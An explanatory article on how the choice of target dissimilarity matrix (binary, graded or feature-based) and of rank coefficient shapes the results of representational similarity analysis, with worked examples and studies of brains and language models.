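# How the choice of target geometry shapes the results of representational similarity analysis

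## What representational similarity analysis measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a statistical method for describing how a brain region or an artificial neural network arranges the things it responds to, and for comparing such arrangements. A researcher presents a set of stimuli (pictures, sounds, words), records the activity that each one produces, and makes a table of the distance between each pair of activity patterns. The researcher then correlates this table with a second one, which holds distances either measured in another system or predicted by a hypothesis. Neuroscientists have used RSA under that name since 2008, and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, now use it on language models.

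When the second table comes from a hypothesis, a researcher has to construct it, and the result depends considerably on how they do so. For example, a researcher can turn the claim that a network separates animals from tools into numbers by using two categories, graded steps or weighted features, and each version can produce a different score from the same recording. The coefficient used to compare the tables and the choice of stimuli also matter. Changing any of these can alter which of two rival hypotheses scores higher.

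### Activity patterns as points in a space

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat a brain region as a space with one dimension for each neuron. A stimulus drives every neuron to some level of activity, and those levels are the coordinates of a point. The same goes for a layer of a network, with artificial units in place of neurons: in a layer of 4,000 units, each input becomes a list of 4,000 numbers and so a point in 4,000 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but distance in it works as it does on paper. In a layer of two units, a stimulus that sets the units to 3 and 4 lies at a distance of 5 from a stimulus that leaves both at zero, by Pythagoras. With more units the sum under the root gets longer:

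d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]

This is Euclidean distance; many studies prefer other measures, such as 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns.

A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is a square table that holds the dissimilarity between every pair of stimuli in one representation. Suppose a network layer responds to pictures of a dog, a cat, a hammer and a saw, and the distances between its responses are as follows.

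| | dog | cat | hammer | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| **cat** | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| **hammer** | 9 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| **saw** | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Four points in ordinary three-dimensional space can have exactly these distances, so a layer of three units could produce them. The diagonal is zero because each pattern is identical to itself, and the lower half repeats the upper half, so only six distances carry information. In general, n stimuli give n(n − 1)/2 such distances.

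The small numbers form two blocks, one for the animals and one for the tools, and the large numbers fill the rest. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) use an imaginary experiment on thirty ripe and thirty unripe apples to explain how to read such blocks. Large distances between ripe and unripe apples indicate that the brain area is sensitive to ripeness. Small distances among the ripe apples indicate that it is insensitive to other differences among them. An area that carries no information about the apples yields a table with only noise and no blocks.

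An RDM does not record the position or orientation of the cloud of points, because shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole cloud leaves every distance the same, as Laakso and Cottrell (1998) pointed out in *How Can I Know What You Think?*. Correlating two RDMs also discards the overall scale. An RDM also omits which unit did what, and this omission makes it possible to compare different systems. To compare activity patterns directly, a researcher would have to match each neuron in one brain to a neuron in the other. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, observe that no such match can exist, since two individuals do not even have the same number of neurons. The rows and columns of an RDM stand for stimuli, however, so two systems that received the same stimuli have RDMs with the same rows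 and columns.

RSA also differs from decoding, the other common way to examine activity patterns, in which a researcher trains a classifier to tell two classes of stimuli apart. If the classifier succeeds, the patterns contain information that distinguishes the classes, but this shows much less about how the patterns are arranged. Kriegeskorte and Kievit sketch eight different layouts of points in which some classifier could distinguish the two classes. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a linear decoder picks out a single projection of the geometry, whereas the full set of distances, given suitable treatment of the noise, captures the information available in any linear projection.

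### The steps of an analysis

The researcher first records activity. In a brain, this may mean counting the spikes of single neurons or using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue (voxels). In a network, it means running each input and saving a layer's activations. The researcher then uses these activity patterns to compute the measured RDM, like the table above.

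The next step is to write the target RDM, the RDM that the hypothesis predicts. Neuroscience papers usually call it a model RDM. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) uses that term for RDMs that come from a concept, a computational simulation or people's behaviour. For the hypothesis that the layer separates animals from tools, the simplest target gives 0 to the two same-category pairs and 1 to the four pairs of an animal and a tool.

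Then the researcher lists the entries above the diagonal of each RDM, in the same order, and correlates the two lists. The researcher leaves out the diagonal because it is zero in every RDM and would inflate the correlation.

| Pair | Measured distance | Rank of measured distance | Target: animals and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| hammer–saw | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| cat–saw | 6 | 3 | 1 |
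| dog–saw | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| cat–hammer | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| dog–hammer | 9 | 6 | 1 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when one plots them against each other. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). For lists a and b with means ā and b̄, the formula is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here the measured distances average 5.83 and the target values average 0.67. The products in the numerator add up to 6.67. The two sums of squares are 38.83 and 1.33, and the square root of their product is 7.20, so r = 6.67/7.20, or 0.93.

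Many studies first replace the distances with their ranks, so the smallest distance becomes 1, the next smallest 2, and so on. Pearson's correlation of the ranks is Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. Squaring all six measured distances doesn't change their order, so Spearman's correlation between the original and squared distances is exactly 1, while Pearson's is 0.99. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations because an instrument such as fMRI may distort the true distances in unknown ways, so a target can reasonably be expected to predict which distances are larger, but seldom by how much.

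The last step is to test whether the score could have arisen by chance. The ordinary significance test for a correlation does not apply, because the entries of an RDM depend on one another. With 92 stimuli there are 4,186 pairs, and each stimulus appears in 91 of them. The usual solution is to shuffle the stimulus labels of one RDM, recompute the correlation, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the original. The four pictures are too few for this test to reach significance. Four items can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a third of all shuffles reproduce the split into animals and tools, and the p-value cannot fall below 1/3 however clean the data are.

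### From similarity judgments to neural networks

Representational similarity analysis builds on an idea from 1970, when the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued for looking at whether relations among internal representations mirror relations among the objects they represent, rather than whether each representation resembles its object. They called this match between relations a second-order isomorphism. For example, the representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light.

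Laakso and Cottrell brought the idea to artificial networks in 1998. They were replying to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who doubted that anyone could establish whether two networks with different units represent their inputs in the same way. Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into five colour names, using four numerical encodings of the samples and five networks for each encoding. They then measured the distances between hidden-layer patterns within each network and correlated these distances between networks. The correlation was above 0.87 for networks that shared an encoding. It stayed above 0.8 across three of the four encodings and was somewhat lower for the fourth, which numbered the samples in sequence.

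The method got its present name ten years later, when Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini published *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They proposed the RDM as a way to compare brain recordings, behaviour and computational simulations, which share no units. They demonstrated it by comparing fMRI patterns from two visual areas with simulations of varying complexity.

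### Comparing two systems and testing a hypothesis

Much of the best-known work with RSA compares two measured systems. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same 92 images to two monkeys and four people. In both species they measured activity in inferior temporal cortex, a region late in the visual pathway, using recordings from 674 single neurons in the monkeys and fMRI in the people. The two RDMs correlated at 0.49. A shared division between animate and inanimate things could have been enough to produce this correlation, so they repeated the calculation within each category. The correlation was 0.51 among the animate images and 0.20 among the inanimate ones. They found no significant correlation among human faces alone.

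Recent work on language models uses the same method. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) takes ratings of 766 words on ten semantic dimensions, from people and from language models, and compares the resulting RDMs using Spearman's correlation. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares the hidden states of language models, layer by layer, with five reference tables, two of which come from the models' own behaviour in word-association tasks. A high correlation in such a study means that two systems arrange the same items in similar ways, but it does not show what the shared arrangement consists of.

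Pohl and colleagues consider comparison across systems perhaps the most powerful application of RSA, but they keep it apart from the question of what evidence establishes that a system represents a given feature. To get at that question with RSA, a researcher compares one system with a written hypothesis, and only then does the choice of target arise. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, offer a clear case. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial language in which each input names a shade of colour and a variety of shape, and the correct output is one of eight labels such as "red circle". One target scored each pair of inputs by the number of attributes they share: two, one or none. The other came from neural collapse, a theory on which training eventually pushes all inputs with the same label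 onto one point and spaces the labels equally, so it distinguished only same-label pairs from the rest. The correlation with the first target rose early in training and then declined; the correlation with the second grew later, especially in larger networks. (Zhao and colleagues work with similarities instead of dissimilarities. They regard the two as equivalent, and turning both tables upside down does leave their correlation unchanged.)

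Zhao and colleagues could learn from these curves because they had two targets. A result from one target is much harder to interpret, because a positive correlation shows that the target captures some of the structure in the measured RDM, and many different targets can do that. In the example of the four pictures, someone might believe that the layer encodes physical bulk. They could place the hammer at 1, the saw at 2, the cat at 3 and the dog at 4, and use the difference between two positions as the predicted distance. This target correlates with the measured distances at 0.85, compared with 0.93 for the target that separates animals from tools. But the layer may not encode bulk at all. Both animals in the set are bulkier than both tools, so any layer that separates the categories will tend to fit a target for size as well.

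Larger stimulus sets do not remove the problem. Nili and colleagues simulated noisy data from 12 subjects for a brain region with a known geometry, using 92 stimuli, and tested a range of candidate RDMs against the data. All but one were significantly related to it. The true geometry scored significantly higher than the others, but a researcher who had tested only one of the others would very probably have reported a significant result for the wrong geometry.

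The same thing happens with real networks. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, examined how six language models represent the numbers from 4 to 20. One target, the smooth one, set the distance between two numbers to the difference of their logarithms. Another target added a fixed jump for pairs on opposite sides of 10, where numerals gain a second digit. In Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the smooth target reached a Spearman correlation of 0.921 at its best layer and the target with the jump reached 0.940. The target with the jump scored higher at every layer in the main analysis, in all six models. If Cacioli had tested only the smooth target, 0.921 would have looked like excellent support for a number line with no break, because the sign of a boundary at 10 is the gap of about 0.02 between the two scores.

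## Binary, graded and feature-based targets

A gap of 0.02 between two scores means little to a reader who does not know exactly which dissimilarities each target specifies. For example, the phrase "the network separates animals from tools" does not specify whether the saw is as far from the dog as the hammer is, so anyone building a target RDM from it has to decide.

The three main kinds of target are binary, graded and feature-based. A binary target assigns one value to pairs in the same category and another to all other pairs. A graded target uses several ordered levels of dissimilarity or a continuous scale. A feature-based target is built from a list of each stimulus's features, with a weight for each feature. The three overlap, since a single yes-or-no feature gives a binary target, but they commit the researcher to different claims.

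### Binary targets and the two readings of a tie

If cᵢ is the category of stimulus i, the binary target is

tᵢⱼ = 0 if cᵢ = cⱼ, and 1 otherwise

For the dog, cat, hammer and saw, this is the earlier target of two zeros and four ones. Comparing each of the six pairs with every other pair gives 15 comparisons. Seven are ties, meaning that the target gives both pairs the same dissimilarity. Six of the ties are between animal–tool pairs, and one is between dog–cat and hammer–saw.

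A tie can mean that the two distances are equal. The hypothesis then fails on the example network, where the dog is 9 from the hammer but the cat is only 6 from the saw. A tie can also mean that the hypothesis doesn't predict which distance is larger. Then only the other eight comparisons count, each between a same-category pair and an animal–tool pair. The same-category pair is closer in all eight, so the hypothesis succeeds completely.

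The same zeros and ones can mean that tied pairs are equally dissimilar or that the target makes no prediction about how they differ, so the matrix alone doesn't show which the researcher meant. In practice, the choice of comparator determines which claim is tested, often without the researcher noticing. Pearson's correlation gave this target 0.93 instead of 1 because it counts the spread among tied pairs as error, and rank correlations differ in how they score ties. Nili and colleagues describe categorical targets as predictions of equal dissimilarity, but they also prefer to assume that a target predicts only the order of the distances. The "no prediction" reading is probably closer to what most researchers believe. Someone who proposes that a brain region separates animals from tools rarely means that the region does not distinguish a dog from a cat, which a distance of 0 would literally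 imply.

With more than two categories, the same formula gives the equidistant target, in which every class is equally far from every other. A researcher may intend this equal spacing. The theory behind the collapsed target of Zhao and colleagues, for example, predicts equal spacing between labels. In other cases it is only a by-product of the format. *Decoding spatiotemporal features of emotional body language in social interactions* (Keck, Zabicki and colleagues, 2022) used 48 short films in which moving dots showed two people acting out happiness, affection, sadness or anger. Its binary target for emotion puts happiness as far from affection as from anger.

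### Lines, trees and circles

Keck and colleagues also had viewers rate how pleasant each scene was, from −5 to +5, and used the absolute difference between two ratings as a distance. If a viewer rates a happy scene +4, an affectionate one +3 and an angry one −4, the three distances are 1, 8 and 7, whereas the binary target sets all three to 1. The two targets led to different conclusions about body movement. RDMs built from the speed and acceleration of the actors' movements corresponded to viewers' emotion categories, while RDMs built from posture corresponded to the pleasantness ratings. Some of this difference could come from the comparator, since the study used Kendall's rank correlation for the categories and Pearson's for the ratings.

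The simplest graded target is the difference between two items' ratings, which places the items on a line. More generally, *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For example, years form an interval, hues form a circle and a hierarchy of concepts forms a tree. The table gives the usual ways to turn these shapes into targets.

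| Target | Distance between two stimuli | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Equidistant | 0 within a class, 1 between classes | No two classes are closer than any other two |
| Line | Difference between their positions | Equal steps have equal size, and the two ends are farthest apart |
| Logarithmic line | Difference between the logarithms of their positions | Equal ratios have equal size, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 50 and 100 |
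| Tree | Height of the lowest branching point that joins them | Members of a subgroup are equally far from everything outside it |
| Circle | Steps along the shorter way round, or the straight line across | The last item is next to the first |

Each extra level makes the target more specific, and so easier to refute. Suppose a researcher turns the four pictures into a tree in which animals are more alike than tools: 1 for dog–cat, 2 for hammer–saw and 3 for the rest. This correctly resolves one of the seven ties, since the measured distances for dog–cat and hammer–saw are 2 and 3, yet Pearson's correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.90. The new values also place hammer–saw halfway between dog–cat and the animal–tool pairs, but in the network it lies much nearer to dog–cat. Extra detail can help when it is accurate. In the simulation by Nili and colleagues, a categorical target with some added structure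 among the animate images scored second only to the true geometry.

### Adding up features

Most stimuli differ in several ways at once, and a feature-based target can include all of them. It relies on Pythagoras. If each feature has its own axis in the representation, at right angles to the others, the squared distance between two stimuli is the sum of their squared differences on each feature:

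d²ᵢⱼ = w₁²(fᵢ₁ − fⱼ₁)² + w₂²(fᵢ₂ − fⱼ₂)² + …

Here fᵢ₁ is the value of stimulus i on the first feature, and the weight w₁ is the distance that one unit of that feature covers. The target RDM of squared distances is therefore a weighted sum of one RDM per feature, with non-negative weights. Unsquared distances do not add in this way. For example, differences of 3 and 4 on two features give a distance of 5, not 7. The sum also fails if two axes meet at an angle θ other than 90°, because each entry then gains the term 2w₁w₂ cos θ (fᵢ₁ − fⱼ₁)(fᵢ₂ − fⱼ₂).

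In the four-picture example, the features could be category, with a weight of 2, and bulk (hammer 1, saw 2, cat 3, dog 4), with a weight of 1.

| Pair | Category, squared | Bulk, squared | Sum | Predicted distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| hammer–saw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 3 |
| cat–saw | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.24 | 6 |
| dog–saw | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2.83 | 7 |
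| cat–hammer | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2.83 | 8 |
| dog–hammer | 4 | 9 | 13 | 3.61 | 9 |

Distances predicted from category and bulk together correlate with the measured ones at 0.98, compared with 0.93 for category alone and 0.85 for bulk alone. But if category has a weight of 1 instead of 2, the correlation drops to 0.93, which is no better than category alone. A researcher who picks the weights after seeing the data needs to test them on new stimuli.

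The features can also come from people. In *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features*, Martin, Douglas and colleagues (2018) asked 1,600 people each to list the features of one of 40 objects. The similarity of these lists gave a conceptual target. A hairdryer and a comb share features such as "used to style hair", while a hairdryer and a gun share none. Another 1,185 people rated how alike the objects look, which gave a visual target that places the hairdryer close to the gun. The study used objects for which the two targets were almost unrelated (a Kendall correlation of 0.01), so that their effects could be distinguished. When people in the scanner judged visual properties, activity in lateral occipital cortex, which processes shape, correlated with the visual target at 0.045 and with the conceptual one at −0.006. Perirhinal cortex, deeper in the temporal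 lobe, reflected both.

Word2vec, a program that learns word vectors from text, would have been a more convenient target, but it would have mixed conceptual and visual similarity. Martin and colleagues also computed word2vec distances between the same 40 words, and these correlated with both the conceptual target (0.11) and the visual one (0.04). A low correlation between two targets is a property of the stimuli and does not establish that the brain represents the two features along perpendicular axes.

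### The days of the week

Two reasonable graded targets can disagree substantially. For example, a researcher might place the days of the week on a line from Monday to Sunday, or on a circle, and count the steps between the days in each of the 21 pairs.

| Example | Pairs of this kind | Line | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday–Tuesday | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Monday–Wednesday | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Monday–Thursday | 4 | 3 | 3 |
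| Monday–Friday | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Monday–Saturday | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Monday–Sunday | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The line and circle targets agree on 15 of the 21 pairs and differ on the other six, most of all on Monday and Sunday. The mean distance is 2.67 for the line and 2 for the circle. The products of the deviations add up to 12, and the sums of squares are 46.67 and 14, so Pearson's correlation is 12/√(46.67 × 14), or 0.47. Spearman's is 0.62. A network that arranged the days in a perfect circle would therefore score 0.47 against the line.

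The line also depends on where the week starts. A third target runs from Sunday to Saturday, as many calendars do, and a fourth is binary, with weekdays in one category and Saturday and Sunday in the other. These are the Pearson correlations among all four:

| | Line from Monday | Line from Sunday | Circle | Weekday/weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Line from Monday** | 1 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
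| **Line from Sunday** | 0.25 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| **Circle** | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.23 |
| **Weekday/weekend** | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 1 |

The line that starts on Monday and the line that starts on Sunday have a correlation of only 0.25. A network that encoded only whether a day falls on the weekend would score 0.53 against the Monday line, higher than the perfect circle does.

The equidistant target is missing from the table because it cannot be tested on seven stimuli. All 21 of its entries are 1, so they have no variance and the correlation is undefined. With two sentences for each day there are 91 pairs, and the target can be tested because the seven pairs within a day have a distance of 0. A perfect circle then scores 0.56 against it. Repeating stimuli can also make rival targets more similar. The correlation between the circle and the line from Monday rises from 0.47 to 0.60 because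 both assign zero distance to sentences about the same day.

### Distances that no set of points can have

A target matrix can contain distances that no arrangement of points could produce, as the circle of steps does. Monday to Thursday is three steps, the sum of the three single steps between them, so the days from Monday to Thursday must lie on a straight line. By the same argument, so must the days from Tuesday to Friday. The two lines share three days, so they are the same line, and Monday and Friday must be four steps apart, but the target has them three apart.

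There is a general test, which also underlies classical multidimensional scaling, a method for turning a table of distances back into points. Square the distances and compute

bᵢⱼ = −½(d²ᵢⱼ − rᵢ − rⱼ + m)

where rᵢ is the mean of row i of the squared matrix and m is the mean of the whole matrix. If the points exist, bᵢⱼ is the inner product of points i and j measured from the centre of the cloud: multiply their coordinates axis by axis and add up the results. The eigenvalues of this centred matrix then give the total squared spread of the points along each of a set of perpendicular axes. A squared spread cannot be negative, so the points exist exactly when no eigenvalue is negative, and the number of positive eigenvalues is the number of dimensions they need. For the circle of steps the eigenvalues are 8.38, 0.41 and −1.79, each occurring twice, and 0.

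The circle of steps is still useful. Seven points evenly spaced on a real circle of radius 1 have straight-line distances of 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 for one, two and three steps. Pearson's correlation between the two versions is 0.99, and both put the distances in the same order, so a rank correlation gives the same result with either. If the comparator uses the size of the distances, no network could fully match the version in steps. Feature-based targets computed from coordinates avoid this problem because their distances come from actual points.

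The equidistant target passes the test, but it needs one dimension fewer than the number of classes. Three classes form a triangle, four form a tetrahedron, and seven days need six dimensions. The equidistant target for the days can be built from three circles of radius 1 on perpendicular planes. Each day lies one seventh of a turn after the day before on the first circle, two sevenths on the second, and three sevenths on the third. For Monday and Tuesday, the squared distances on the three circles are 0.75, 2.45 and 3.80, which add up to 7. For Monday and Wednesday they are 2.45, 3.80 and 0.75, and every other pair also gives a total of 7. The first circle alone gives the familiar ring. A network could fall anywhere between the ring and the equidistant arrangement, and a feature-based target with a weight for each circle would cover that range.

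### Circular features in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found rings of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation pattern into a few learned directions, to search for groups of directions that work together. In some of these groups, the days of the week or the months of the year lay on a circle in calendar order. The researchers then moved a network's activity to a different point on the circle while it answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activity.

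These circles appear in plots of two chosen dimensions, usually the second and third principal components (the directions along which the points spread out most, in order), but an RDM normally uses all the dimensions. Modell and colleagues plotted the days and months from Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that the ring bends considerably through the third. They saw similar bending in GPT-2's representation of the years of the twentieth century. The order of the years along the curve matched the calendar with a Spearman correlation above 0.99, but the curve is far from straight. A target of differences in years would therefore match distances along the curve much better than it would match the straight-line distances in an ordinary RDM.

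A theory of where the rings come from also predicts some of this bending. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them. From this, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that simple word-embedding programs, which learn from such counts, must place the months on a sum of circles like the three above. It also reports similar shapes in large language models. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval, the squared radius of the nth circle is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where a larger σ means a slower decline. The second circle therefore always has more than a quarter of the squared radius of the first, so a flat circle is a simplification even where the theory holds exactly. When σ is very small, the radii are nearly equal and the words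 approach the equidistant arrangement. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths for embeddings of musical chords.

The best-fitting shape also depends on the task. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared seven target shapes, including lines, circles and equidistant clusters. For each shape, they searched for a three-dimensional projection of the activations whose distances matched it, then measured the error on held-out examples. The prompts described three people and the date on which each did something. When the prompt asked who came first, a circle fitted best in most networks. When it asked who belonged to a given season, equidistant clusters fitted best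 in all eight. The errors for different shapes were often close, and Tiblias and colleagues had to resample the data many times to separate them. Their method is more lenient than ordinary RSA, because a shape needs to fit only some projection of the activations, while an RDM also reflects everything else the layer encodes.

It is harder to tell whether the ring is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day towards its neighbour on the circle, as expected if the space between Monday and Tuesday represented the hours between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt the interpretation. Explicit clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar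 size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, the activity moved towards the centre of the ring and mostly stayed in line with one of them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the network has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. They caution that weekdays are themselves discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

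An RDM of the seven day names cannot show whether the days form a continuous ring or seven separate points on a ring, because both predict the same 21 distances. Testing this requires stimuli that should fall between the days, such as "11 pm on Monday". For those, Gupta and colleagues obtained results that favour a feature-based target, with one RDM for the day and another for the hour, over a finer scale around the ring. They also found that the surrounding text moves all seven days together. In excerpts from the web, this scattered the patterns for a single day by 0.65 of the ring's radius, and the scatter fell to 0.23 after they removed the part that all seven days shared. An RDM therefore mixes the effect of the day with the effect of the sentence unless the researcher uses the same sentences for every day.

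A network can represent months as a circle at one stage of its processing but not at another. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found a circle at the word "August" but could not reliably find one in layer 18 at the end of the prompt, where the calculation took place. There the network added 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converted 14 into February. Layer 18 kept sums of 9 and 21 distinct, although both lead to September and would share a point on a twelve-month circle. A researcher who tested a circular target at "August" would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who tested it at the end of the prompt.

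### Targets for a vocabulary in training

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, used most of these kinds of target. They examined token embeddings, the vectors a language model stores for the words in its vocabulary, at 153 points in the training of Pythia 12B and 186 in the training of OLMo 7B. At each point they computed distances between words and compared them with the targets using Kendall's rank correlation.

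Three targets were binary. In the first, two words had a distance of 0 if they shared a part of speech. The second used shared tags in the online dictionary Wiktionary (such as "transitive" or "informal"), and the third used shared classes in VerbNet, a database that groups verbs by the sentence patterns they allow. A fourth target was graded, with a distance of 0 for words that shared both a part of speech and a tag, 0.25 for words that shared only a part of speech, and 0.5 for words that shared only a tag. The control used random words sorted into groups of the same sizes as the VerbNet classes.

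No arrangement of points can match the part-of-speech target's distances exactly. A word that is often both a noun and a verb, such as "run", has a distance of 0 from every noun and every verb, but a noun and a verb have a distance of 1 from each other. "Run" would therefore have to be in two places at once. If the target only predicts which distances are smaller, an arrangement is possible, because "run" can lie between the nouns and the verbs.

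In Pythia, the scores for all three binary targets peaked at around 15% of training and then settled at a lower level. The graded target scored higher than any of them, and its score rose more steadily and levelled off later. The graded target suggests that the embeddings go on organising words by combinations of properties, whereas the binary targets alone might have suggested that they learn grammar early and then lose some of it. However, a target with more levels also has fewer ties, which can itself affect a rank correlation. In OLMo, the part-of-speech score kept rising instead of declining.

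The targets for meaning came from people's ratings of word pairs. These cover only a few hundred pairs, so most cells of the matrix are empty and drop out of the comparison. Leaving a cell empty is a clear way to make no prediction about a pair, but it cannot express that two pairs are both far apart in an unknown order. The results also depended on what people were asked to rate. At the end of training, Pythia's distances correlated at 0.56 with ratings of similarity, as between "car" and "truck", but only at 0.21 with ratings of relatedness, as between "car" and "road". GloVe, an older method of making word vectors, had almost the same correlation with similarity (0.59) but a much higher one with relatedness (0.50).

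The last two targets measured how common a word is. One used the difference in frequency rank, so the most common word and the third most common are 2 apart. The other used the difference in the number of occurrences, which puts the same two words 2.3 billion apart. The score for rank rose steadily throughout training, while the score for raw counts went up and down. The two targets differ even under a rank correlation, because it ranks the distances between words rather than the words themselves. Suppose four words occur 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 times. By rank, the first and second words are closer together (1) than the second and fourth (2), but by count they are much farther apart (900 against 99). If Papadimitriou and Prince had used only counts, they would have missed the clearest sign that the vocabulary was still reorganising long after the scores for grammar had peaked.

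## How rank correlations score tied predictions

Papadimitriou and Prince split each level of their part-of-speech target in two, and the resulting graded grammar target scored higher than the original. The graded target has fewer ties, but whether that raised its score depends on the coefficient. Rank correlations differ in how they treat ties, sometimes by enough to change which of two targets scores higher.

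### Why most studies compare ranks

Spearman's correlation is a common choice in neuroimaging, according to *The topology of representational geometry*. The usual reason, which Nili and colleagues give, is that a target predicts the order of the distances but not their size.

*Geometric Stability* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing transformation of the distances leaves their ranks unchanged, because it preserves their order and keeps tied distances tied. The choice between Euclidean distance and correlation distance still matters, because the two can order the same pairs differently.

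Recent studies justify Spearman's correlation in similar terms. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* uses it to compare neural activity with distances between locations on a screen, because it does not assume a linear relationship. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* uses it to compare networks with people's similarity judgments, on the grounds that it is scale invariant, unlike Pearson's. In fact, Pearson's correlation is also unaffected by overall scale, but unlike Spearman's, it changes when the values are stretched unevenly.

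### Four coefficients

Let m be the number of distances in each RDM, which is 6 for the four pictures. Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation of the ranks, and tied distances share the average of the ranks they occupy. If Rᵢ and Sᵢ are the ranks in the two lists, with means R̄ and S̄,

ρ = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

Kendall's coefficients count comparisons instead. There are N = m(m − 1)/2 ways to choose two distances and ask which is larger. Let C be the number of comparisons on which the two lists agree and D the number on which they disagree. Then tau-a is

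τa = (C − D) / N

A comparison that is tied in either list adds nothing to C or D, but it still counts in N. Tau-b takes ties out of the denominator. With T₁ tied comparisons in one list and T₂ in the other,

τb = (C − D) / √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)]

In papers, "Kendall's correlation" often means tau-b, because the standard functions in Matlab and Python's SciPy library compute tau-b by default.

Rho-a is the average Spearman correlation over all the ways of breaking the ties at random. Nobody has to do the random draws, because there is an exact formula, which uses the same average ranks as rho:

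ρa = 12 ΣRᵢSᵢ / (m³ − m) − 3(m + 1)/(m − 1)

This is the same as dividing the numerator of Spearman's formula by (m³ − m)/12, the sum of squared deviations of the ranks 1 to m when there are no ties. For six distances, this sum is 17.5.

### A reversal with six distances

The measured distances for the four pictures have ranks 1 to 6. The table lists them next to the binary target and a more detailed one.

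| Pair | Measured rank | Binary target | Average rank of binary target | Detailed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| hammer–saw | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| cat–saw | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 |
| dog–saw | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| cat–hammer | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 4 |
| dog–hammer | 6 | 1 | 4.5 | 6 |

Both targets put the two same-category pairs below the four animal–tool pairs, so both get the same eight comparisons right. The binary target leaves the other seven tied, while the detailed target gets four of them right and three wrong.

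| Coefficient | Binary target | Detailed target |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 12/√(17.5 × 12) = 0.83 | 13.5/17.5 = 0.77 |
| Tau-b | 8/√(15 × 8) = 0.73 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Tau-a | 8/15 = 0.53 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Rho-a | 12/17.5 = 0.69 | 13.5/17.5 = 0.77 |

The binary target scores higher than the detailed target under Spearman's rho and tau-b, but lower under tau-a and rho-a. The detailed target has the larger numerator in every case, by 13.5 to 12 for the two rhos and 9 to 8 for the two taus, so the reversal comes entirely from the denominators. Tied ranks are less spread out than untied ones, so the squared deviations of the binary target's ranks add up to 12 instead of 17.5, and Spearman's formula divides by the square root of that sum. Tau-b's denominator also shrinks, because an 8 replaces one of its 15s.

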